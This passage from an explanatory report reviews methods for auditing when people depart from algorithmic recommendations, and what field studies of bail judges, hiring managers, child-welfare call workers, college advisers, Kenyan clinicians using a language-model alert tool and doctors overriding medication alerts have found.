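Before choosing a method, an auditor has to decide what to ask, such as whether departures help on average compared with following every recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess write the expected result of advised decisions as the result of following the tool plus the gain or loss from departures. For the inspectors, following the tool would give 120 + x and departures change that by 12 − x, for a total of 132.

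Another question is whether a particular person's departures help. An office can gain from departures overall even if one inspector skips recommended buildings that have many violations. A third question is whether people decide better when they see the recommendation than when they don't. Invented error counts for two offices show how much the answers to these questions can differ.

| Wrong choices per 1,000 cases | Staff without the tool | Staff with the tool | Following the tool every time |
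|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Second office | 60 | 75 | 110 |

In the first office, showing staff the tool prevents 30 errors, but their departures cause 20 errors that following it would have avoided. In the second, departures prevent 35 errors, but staff would make even fewer errors without the tool. A manager who knew only whether departures helped or hurt might therefore drop the first office's tool and keep the second's.

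### Borrowing outcomes from similar cases

The simplest way to estimate x is to use outcomes from cases where the auditor can see them. Half of the 240 buildings that staff inspected on the tool's advice had violations, so perhaps half of the 60 skipped ones did too. That would make x about 30 and would suggest that the staff's departures missed many violations. A more careful auditor would match each skipped building with inspected ones of the same age, size and history.

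Both versions assume that staff skipped no building for an unrecorded reason that also affects its chance of a violation. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, many existing methods for selectively observed data rely on this assumption. But people often depart from recommendations because of unrecorded facts that affect the outcome. If the inspectors knew that the owners had just rewired the 60 buildings, x might be 3, and matching on the recorded facts would not reveal it.

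Borrowing also requires that, for every type of case, people sometimes make the choice that reveals the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption. If every inspector skips newly built bungalows, there are no inspected ones to borrow from, and no one can find out whether a tool was right to recommend inspecting them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single answers only when both assumptions hold, and gives a range when people may have used information that the record lacks.

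### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can calculate a range by trying every possible value of the missing outcomes, without assuming anything about why staff departed. By departing, staff found at most 12 more violations than they would have by following the recommendations (if none of the 60 skipped buildings had violations) and at most 48 fewer (if all 60 did).

This range is valid but too wide to show whether the departures helped. We can narrow it by assuming that the skipped buildings were no worse than the recommended ones that staff did inspect. Then x is at most 30, and the largest possible loss falls to 18. That assumption would be wrong if inspectors avoided hostile landlords whose buildings were in unusually bad condition.

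Bounds are narrower when fewer departures hide outcomes. If the staff had skipped only 10 recommended buildings and still found 12 violations in their extra inspections, x could not have exceeded 10. The bounds alone would have shown that the staff found more violations by departing from the recommendations than they missed.

When a judge sets cash bail against advice to release, the judge makes one more error than the tool if the person would have stayed out of trouble, and one fewer if the person would have committed a crime. Each hidden departure of this kind therefore widens the range of possible differences between the judge's errors and the tool's by two. The 70 in Dane County leave a range 140 errors wide, or about 15 percentage points of the 948 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow such ranges by using defendants' records and a second group of cases in which the judge did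 not see the recommendation.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. Lenient judges release more of them, which lets researchers observe outcomes that they can't observe when strict judges detain similar defendants.

Suppose each judge gets 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 miss court. To see how a tool would do at the strict judge's release rate, an auditor proceeds as follows:

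1. Take the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record.
2. Remove the 200 whom the tool rates as the highest risks, which leaves 700.
3. Count how many of those 700 missed court, and compare the number with the strict judge's 56.

If the count is 35, following the tool's ranking would have led to 21 fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail. If the strict judge already had the tool's advice, roughly that many missed dates resulted from departing from its ranking.

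Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues developed this approach in *The selective labels problem* (2017), and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied it to New York City bail decisions in *Human decisions and machine predictions* (2018). It requires judges to hear similar mixes of cases, which random assignment provides, so it fails if the court sends serious charges to its strictest judges.

Even with random assignment, the tool alone did not select the 700 people. The lenient judge had already detained 100 defendants, perhaps because of something she noticed in the courtroom, and the tool's results benefit from that. Rambachan points out that the New York comparison, which pools judges, supports conclusions about their decisions only if the judges have the same private information and the same view of how bad each kind of error is. If the lenient judge is unusually good at reading people,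 the strict judge will look worse compared with the tool than she should.

An auditor using this method can remove people from the lenient judge's released group but can't add anyone she detained, so the auditor can't fully test a tool that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

### Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes

A judge who detains people against a tool's advice may be predicting badly or may worry more about missed court dates than the tool's designers did. Rambachan's test checks whether such a difference in priorities could explain the judge's decisions. It examines one judge at a time and can use other judges' decisions to narrow the range of what might have happened if the people that judge detained had been released.

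Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants before a strict judge and for 100 similar defendants before a lenient one. The lenient judge releases 90, and 9 of them miss court. She detains the other 10, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court. If all 100 defendants in either group were released, between 9 and 19 would therefore miss court. The strict judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court. Of the 40 she detained against the tool's advice, between 3 and 13 would therefore have missed court if released, which is at most 32.5%.

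Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and 40% of them missed court. She detained people whose risk was at most 32.5% while releasing people whose risk was 40%. She could have reduced the number of missed court dates by releasing some of the first group and detaining the same number from the second.

A cautious judge may detain everyone above a 10% risk, and a relaxed one may wait until 50%. In either case, the people she detains should be riskier on average than the people she releases. Rambachan writes the condition as

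max μ₁ ≤ min μ̄₀

where μ₁ is the rate of missed court dates among the people a judge released in a given group, and μ̄₀ is the highest possible rate among those she detained in a given group. The judge's choices fail the test if the riskiest released group has a higher rate than some detained group could possibly have had. Rambachan forms the groups from defendants' recorded characteristics. Forming them from the tool's recommendation, as in this example, makes it a test of the judge's departures.

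The test assumes that the limits on the missing outcomes are valid, which here depends on random assignment. If there is no lenient judge for comparison, the upper limit may rise to 100%, in which case no judge can fail the test. It also assumes that the characteristics that distinguish the groups affect only the judge's predictions, not how much she minds each kind of error. If she releases sick defendants because she thinks jail is especially cruel to them, and the tool often recommends detaining sick people, the test could wrongly indicate a prediction mistake. An auditor can make this less likely by comparing only defendants in similar health, or by checking whether the result holds under different assumptions about what matters to the judge.

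If every characteristic might affect the judge's priorities, almost any pattern of decisions can pass the test. Passing therefore doesn't show that a judge predicts well. This is why Rambachan's estimate that 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes is a minimum. The test also needs a lot of data, because dividing one judge's cases into many groups leaves few in each. The example above ignores the sampling error that would come from having only 100 cases.

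### Randomising whether the recommendation appears

To find out whether showing a recommendation helps, an organisation can show it in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest. The tool still computes a recommendation for every case and a person still makes every decision, so the experiment is possible even where the law forbids automated decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this design gets around selective labels, letting the auditor measure how many errors the display prevents or causes without knowing how many errors there are.

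Here are invented results for 1,000 bail cases in each half.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 590 |
| Released, then arrested | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail, outcome if released unknown | 300 | 280 |

Let S be the number of people in each half who would stay out of trouble if released. S is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. The judge released 560 of these people when the recommendation was hidden and 590 when it was shown, and so set unnecessary bail for S − 560 people in the first case and S − 590 in the second. Showing the recommendation therefore spared 30 people unnecessary bail, whatever S is. It also prevented 10 releases that would have ended in an arrest, so it prevented 40 errors in total.

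The number of errors in each half is still unknown. S could be anywhere from 590 to 860, so the judge working without the tool may have set unnecessary bail for between 30 and 300 people.

The two kinds of error may not matter equally. If one unnecessary bail order is ℓ times as bad as one release that ends in an arrest, the change in total harm is

(change in releases followed by arrest) − ℓ × (change in releases without arrest)

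For the results above, the total is −10 − 30ℓ, an improvement for any ℓ. But if showing the recommendation had led to 20 more releases followed by an arrest and 10 more followed by no arrest, the total would be 20 − 10ℓ. Showing it would then reduce harm only if we judge an unnecessary bail order to be more than twice as bad as a release that ends in an arrest.

The auditor can use this method without knowing why the judge made any decision, but the recommendation must affect the defendant only through that decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told defendants that the tool had rated them dangerous and they behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change decisions in others. A judge who sees the tool's advice in every other case may learn patterns in its recommendations and apply them when the advice is hidden, which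 would lead the auditor to underestimate the effect of showing it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to reduce this risk.

An auditor can use the same arithmetic without an experiment, for instance if one courtroom got the tool a year before another. But then the auditor has to assume that the two courtrooms' cases were alike after allowing for recorded differences.

The experiment also gives some information about departures. Suppose the tool recommends cash bail in 400 cases in each half. When the judge sees the recommendation, 140 of those 400 people are released and stay out of trouble. An auditor who saw only these cases might praise the judge for correcting the tool 140 times. But if the judge released 150 such people when the recommendation was hidden, showing it reduced the number of correct disagreements by 10. Ben-Michael and colleagues make this kind of comparison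 to account for how often the judge and the tool would have disagreed anyway.

The auditor can still only partly learn from the experiment whether departures improve on following the tool every time, because no group of defendants had the tool make the decisions. The auditor can again only calculate bounds on the difference.

### Testing whether people know something the tool does not

One defence of departures is that people can see things the software can't, such as a patient's grey face or a nervous tenant. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a way to test whether people's judgements contain any such information. It asks whether a person's prediction still helps to predict the outcome once the auditor knows everything in the tool's data. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

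Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's prediction and X is the data available to the tool. It means that among cases with the same data, the person's prediction says nothing more about the outcome. If the evidence contradicts this, the person must be using something outside X.

The paper applies the test to emergency doctors' admission decisions to check whether the doctors use information that a common risk score lacks. A simple version pairs patients a doctor admitted with patients she sent home who had the same recorded data. It keeps only the pairs in which exactly one patient turned out to be seriously ill. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the data, she would have admitted the sick patient in about half of these pairs. If she did so in 15 of 20 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since 20 coin tosses produce 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time.

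This test suits departures well because a tool that uses only the recorded data will give both patients in a pair the same recommendation. The doctor must therefore have followed it for one patient and departed from it for the other. The test then shows whether her departures reflect real differences between patients that are not in the recorded data. An auditor can run it for a whole hospital or, with enough pairs, for one doctor.

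The paired comparison works only if the auditor can see the relevant outcome for both patients. A later diagnosis might provide that, but in bail cases the detained defendant in each pair has no outcome to compare. The decision must also not change the outcome. If admission prevents serious illness, the admitted patients will look healthier and the doctor will seem to know less than she does. The pairs also need to match closely, since a doctor who admits the older of two patients may be relying only on the age in the record.

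A doctor who passes may still make worse decisions than the tool. Suppose she notices a real warning sign that the tool misses and admits 100 extra patients because of it. Of these, 10% are seriously ill, compared with 2% of the patients she sends home, so her departures clearly contain information. But they help only if finding those 10 patients was worth 90 unnecessary admissions.

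## What outcome-based studies of departures have found

Researchers have studied real departures in courts, firms, a child-welfare office, a university and a chain of clinics, and their results differ a lot. Most bail judges in one large city did harm when they departed from a risk score, but in an experiment elsewhere the judge did better than the tool. Child-welfare staff caught some of the errors made by a tool that was running on faulty data.

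### Bail judges who overruled a points score

The most detailed of these studies is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else.

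The judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the tool would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Court data also showed which released defendants missed court or were arrested again, either of which counts as misconduct in the study.

Judges differ in how many people they release, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. They estimated the missing outcomes, those of people who were not released, by comparing lenient and strict judges. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere between 0% and 98%, based on worst-case bounds.

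Compared with following the score at the same release rate, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score. An estimated 69% did worse than random release, though that figure is uncertain by almost 30 percentage points either way.

Judges do worse than random if the defendants they detain are less likely to commit misconduct than those they release, and the study's totals suggest this may have happened. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have raised this to 14.7. Detaining 17 people in every 100 therefore prevented about 1.5 cases of misconduct, so only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct if released, compared with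 15.9% of those the judges did release. The estimate is rough, and the true rate among the detained could be as high as 20%, which would mean the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

The other 10% of judges beat the score when they departed from it. Luck can't explain all the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half did, on average, about 0.7 points worse than it in the second.

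Angelova and colleagues wanted to find out what distinguished the better judges, but the estimates for individual judges are noisy, so they had to define "better" loosely. They put a judge in the low-skill group if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool, and everyone else in the high-skill group. Some judges in the high-skill group may therefore have done slightly worse than the tool.

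The two groups of judges departed about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The judges didn't differ significantly in years of experience, gender, race, politics or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only statistically significant result among roughly eight characteristics. With that many tests on 62 judges, one such result could easily be due to chance.

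The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the tool ignores. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw, including details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The researchers then built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the tool. High-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, which suggests that the other facts they used improved their decisions. Low-skill judges' actual decisions were worse, so their use of other facts seems to have added mostly noise.

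Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict it better. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also overreacted by detaining many more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates. In a survey about money bail, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

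These conclusions assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more serious limitation for an auditor is that about 600 cases per judge, on average, are too few to identify the good judges reliably. A court could learn that some of its judges deserve more discretion, but not which ones.

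### Why a Wisconsin trial favoured the judge

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found nearly the opposite about departures. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and 24.5% of those where the judge did. Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by about 6 percentage points, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimate that following the tool every time would have led to more errors than the judge made with or without it, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

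The two tools may differ in quality, but the studies also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's decisions. Across both halves of the Dane County trial, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues instead moved the cut-off to match each judge's release rate.

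An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released.

| | Cash bail | Of those, would commit a crime | Unnecessary bail | Crimes missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 80 | 170 | 120 | 290 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 360 | 110 | 250 | 90 | 340 |
| Tool at the judge's cut-off | 250 | 85 | 165 | 115 | 280 |

The tool is slightly better than the judge at ranking people by risk, but it makes 50 more errors because its threshold is stricter. A county with this problem could keep the tool and relax the threshold. The trial doesn't establish that this happened in Dane County, but a judge can make fewer errors than a tool that is better at predicting risk.

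Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from a single county, so the result may not apply elsewhere. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this study the first randomised field trial of whether such tools change judges' decisions. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Managers who hired against a job test

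*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines how long new employees stayed at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often ended up with employees who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that many exceptions come from bias or mistakes rather than useful knowledge about the applicant.

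This study compares managers' habits, so it can't show that any particular exception was a bad idea. A manager who often overrules the test might also be worse at training people, which would make employees leave sooner whoever the manager picked. Some apparent departures may not have been departures, since a manager may hire a low-scoring applicant after the high-scoring one turns the job down. Firms also want more from an employee than a long stay.

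A firm could have identified the managers who made worse hires by looking for unusually high departure rates. The same check would not have helped a court tell good bail judges from bad ones, because both groups departed about equally often.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or not ("screen out"). In August 2016 the county gave its workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which was trained on the county's past reports. For each child in a report, one model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If any child's removal score is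 18 or more, the report gets a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool was missing parts of some families' histories. Most scores on the screen were right or nearly right, but some reports carried a mandatory flag by mistake and others lacked one they should have had.

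The fault made it possible to check whether staff could tell wrong scores from right ones, which no one could ethically have tested by experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. The data include 11,802 reports and also cover the period before the tool. Workers did not screen in 34% of all reports with a mandatory flag and 43% of those with a mistaken one, even though each of these departures needed a supervisor's approval.

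Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The investigations that followed support these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports that workers screened in, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

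A later version of the study, Chouldechova (2022), calls departures from wrong scores "corrective overrides". Workers may simply have been responding to what the caller said, although the term may suggest that they noticed a wrong score and corrected it. If the caller describes a child in serious danger, a worker may send an investigator whatever the screen shows, and the family's correct score will often be high too. This explanation fits well with the finding that workers screened in reports that deserved a mandatory flag at about the same rate whether the displayed score was right or far too low.

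That result is hard to reconcile with the rise in the screen-in rate for reports that deserved a mandatory flag. The rate was 58% before the tool and 71% after it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. If the displayed score did not affect whether these reports were screened in, something else about the tool's introduction must have raised the rate. Alternatively, the reports with badly wrong scores may have differed from the others, for example because the danger was more obvious from the call.

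The study's main weakness is that it compares workers' decisions mostly with the tool's own corrected score. It therefore shows that workers could partly make up for bad data, but not that they could tell when the tool was wrong about a family whose data were right. The investigation results are a more independent check, but they exist only for reports that workers screened in, and opening a case is itself a social worker's judgement.

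### What college advisers know about their students

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of expertise among five advisers at Georgia State University, where software predicts which students are at academic risk. The advisers worked with the treatment group in a randomised trial of intensive advising. After each of 5,269 meetings, they recorded what they had done by choosing from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

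After four years, the 520 students in the trial's treatment group had grade averages 0.16 points higher than those of the 517 students with ordinary advisers, and after six years more of the treatment group had graduated. But the trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgement.

Schechtman and colleagues studied that judgement by adapting the paired test from *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They checked whether an adviser's choice of intervention was related to later grades or enrolment among students with the same recorded data, and found such a relationship for five kinds of intervention. They therefore estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were "plausibly" well targeted with information the software lacked. The advisers' written comments make this estimate more believable, since they often mention money problems,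 family circumstances and career plans.

Schechtman and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, and that no analysis of observational records alone could. If advisers suggested career counselling mainly to students who said in the meeting that their courses were going well, the suggestion would predict good grades even if it helped no one. Chance could also account for one or two of the five results, since there were 20 interventions and more than one outcome to test.

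The study can't identify departures either, because the researchers had no access to the risk predictions the advisers saw. The researchers could tell that an adviser had used outside information, but not whether she had gone against the software.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The most recent field results come from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The clinics' tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the patient's record. It shows a red alert when the model classifies an entry as incorrect or harmful.

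*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of the tool by a team mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, reports that over about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and a later trial measured patient outcomes directly.

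That trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favours the tool but could still be due to chance. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

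A two-week outcome could easily miss some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed an officer who credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If the officer had sent the child home and nothing had gone wrong for 14 days, the trial would probably have recorded no failure.

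Agweyu and colleagues also had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the tool's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. It then judged whether the officer had been justified in following the advice or not. The counts in the paper's flow diagram give these results:

| What the officer did | Alerts | Choices the panel found justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
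| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The departure rate is 23.2% if only outright refusals count and 80.5% if partial refusals are included. The panel considered most departures of both kinds mistaken. It found 8% of refusals justified, about the same as the share of alerts whose advice it did not rate as safe and appropriate (82 of 1,000). If a refusal is justified only when the advice is poor, about the same share of refusals would have been justified had officers refused alerts at random.

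This evidence does not establish that the refusals harmed patients. The panel could wrongly judge a refusal unjustified if an officer skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it but didn't record that reason. The trial also compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't, so it didn't measure whether patients did worse when their officer refused an alert than when their officer followed one. Its small overall effect could mean that officers ignored too much good advice, or that better advice changes little when 98% of patients recover without treatment failure anyway.

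### When departures helped and when they hurt

The table sets the studies side by side. The last column describes the evidence on departures, which in several studies is indirect.

| Setting | What people could know that the tool did not | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, large US city (Angelova and colleagues) | Details of the charges, officers' warnings | Misconduct at the same release rate | Harmful for about 90% of judges, helpful for 10% |
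| Bail, Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | What the judge learned at the hearing | Errors in both directions | Judge made fewer errors than the tool |
| Hiring (Hoffman and colleagues) | Impressions of the applicant | Length of stay | Managers who departed more made worse hires |
| Child welfare (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the full database | Corrected score, then cases opened | More departures where the score was wrong |
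| College advising (Schechtman and colleagues) | Conversations with students | Grades and enrolment | Possible expertise, departures not measured |
| Kenyan clinics (Agweyu and colleagues) | The patient in the room | Expert panel | Most departures judged unjustified |

People had information the tool lacked in all of these settings, so having it can't explain why some departures were good and others bad. Both groups of bail judges read the same kind of report, but only one group used it well. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar split in research on medical guidelines. One study found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no basis in measurable differences between patients. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

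The kind of error the tool makes seems to matter more. In Allegheny County, a worker could open the database and see the family history that the tool had missed. A judge who doubts a risk score has no comparable record to check, because the score predicts whether a defendant will come to court in the future. People are probably better at catching wrong inputs than at improving on a forecast made from correct inputs, though no study has compared the two directly.

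Incentives also affect which recommendations people reject. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is probably because judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended it. They lose that protection when they release someone against the tool's advice, but they risk little by detaining someone against it, because mistaken detentions stay hidden.

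A similar fear could explain why Allegheny workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. A worker has less to fear from sending an unnecessary investigator than from leaving a child in danger. But fear doesn't explain why they departed more often from mistaken mandatory flags, where they had to ask a supervisor for permission to take the riskier option.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Years of experience made no significant difference among bail judges, but in the ear-disease study, junior residents were right much less often than their seniors when they rejected the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that Allegheny's workers may have been able to catch errors because they had learned the job before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start work with the score already on the screen would do as well. If not, an office's departures could get worse as its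 older staff retire, even if the tool never changes.

Some departures also look bad because the person was trying to achieve something the study didn't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on sentencing in Virginia, where age, marital status and employment all predicted departures towards leniency. A judge who gives a young man a short sentence may know that young men reoffend more but think he deserves another chance. But they also report that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which mercy can't explain.

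### From points scores to language models

Most of this evidence comes from studies of simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods, and they could identify only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Allegheny's tool learned from past cases, but like the others it produced a number from recorded facts and couldn't process what was said in a phone call.

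A language model can read free text, which reduces the advantage people get from information the tool lacks. The bail city's points score ignored the pretrial officers' written warnings, and the better judges seem to have gained partly by paying attention to them. A language model could read those warnings too. People would still have information that nobody wrote down, such as how ill a child looks, but a departure that made sense with a points score might add nothing with a language model.

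More information doesn't guarantee a better recommendation, though. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Dane County cases and found that replacing the judge with it would have made decisions less accurate. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

Better tools also make departures harder to get right. Random departures from yes-or-no advice are right only as often as the tool is wrong, so when a tool rarely errs, even fairly skilled staff can do more harm than good unless they rarely depart from its advice. If a hospital replaces an old tool with a much more accurate one, its doctors' old habits of departing will probably do more harm than before, even if the doctors are as skilled as ever.

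The advice also differs in form. A bail score leads to a recommendation to release or detain, while AI Consult may question a diagnosis and a prescription in the same alert. Officers followed more than half of the red alerts only in part, and the methods that work for bail have no obvious way to score partial agreement. An auditor would have to check each recommendation separately, as with a CDS Hooks card that a doctor accepts only in part.

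The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to current systems. Even the Kenyan trial tested a model from May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues describe its results as a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The wide variation in how well people depart from recommendations is the finding most likely to hold, because it depends more on the people than on the software. An organisation with a new tool could check for this variation by recording who departs and tracking the outcomes before it sets one rule for everyone.

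## Judging departures by expert review

For many departures, the outcome can't show whether the decision was right. Most risky prescriptions cause no harm, so a patient will usually recover even if the doctor was wrong to override a drug warning. An auditor can instead use experts' judgement as the reference standard, as the Kenyan trial did for its 1,000 red alerts.

### How a review works

Researchers have often used expert review to study medication alerts, which mostly follow hand-written rules. They usually proceed like this:

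1. Draw a sample of departures from the log.
2. Write criteria for each type of recommendation, and revise them on trial cases.
3. Give two reviewers the patient's file and have each judge the departure alone.
4. Measure how often the two agree.
5. Settle differences by discussion, or ask a third reviewer to decide.

In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) had six clinicians revise their criteria until they agreed on over 90% of 50 trial cases.

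The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. If two reviewers each approve 90% of departures at random, without opening a file, they will still agree 82% of the time. Most studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), two reviewers agreed 94% of the time, and the final verdict was "appropriate" for 66% of the overrides. Chance agreement was therefore about 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55, which gives κ = (0.94 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.87, matching the published figure. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a test in which reviewers agreed on 85% of 487 alerts about patients with kidney injury, but their reliability was only moderate.

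### Two Boston studies

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and Seger, 2014) covers about two million medication orders. The software produced 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers examined the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar study at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and the study rated about 60% of overrides appropriate. According to AHRQ PSNet's entry of the same title (2019), the study covered nearly 340,000 overrides in an older, home-built system, so the results may not apply to the commercial systems most hospitals use.

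These averages hide large differences between types of alert. The table combines the two studies' figures with some from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies.

| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
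| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 57% | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

A hospital could use these figures to decide which alerts to fix. It could remove many of the allergy warnings, because doctors were nearly always right to dismiss them. By the reviewers' criteria, though, doctors were nearly always wrong to dismiss advice about kidney function.

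### What "appropriate" meant

In the outpatient study, the team used patients' charts and published research to develop criteria for each type of alert, and judged an override appropriate if it met them. The inpatient study assessed the reasons prescribers gave. According to Poly and colleagues, the usual test is whether the reason was acceptable under the study's criteria and consistent with the relevant guidelines.

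A small change in the definition of an appropriate override can greatly change the share of overrides that qualify. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* first screened 496 overrides, mainly by how dangerous the drug combination was, and passed 338 of them (68%). It then checked whether the doctors had done what their reasons implied, such as ordering a blood test after choosing "will monitor". Doctors had done so in 214 cases, so the rate falls from 68% to 43% if an appropriate override must include the promised action. The study sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so neither figure describes the typical doctor.

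The quality of the alerts matters as well. Overlapping teams of Boston researchers have produced at least five different rates for kidney-related overrides.

| Setting | Years of data | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients | 2009–2012 | 2.2% |
| Outpatients, study of all alert types | 2009–2011 | 12% |
| Intensive care, older software | 2009–2011 | 27% |
| Outpatients, study of kidney alerts only | 2009–2011 | 29.4% |
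| Intensive care, newer commercial software | 2016–2017 | 87.5% |

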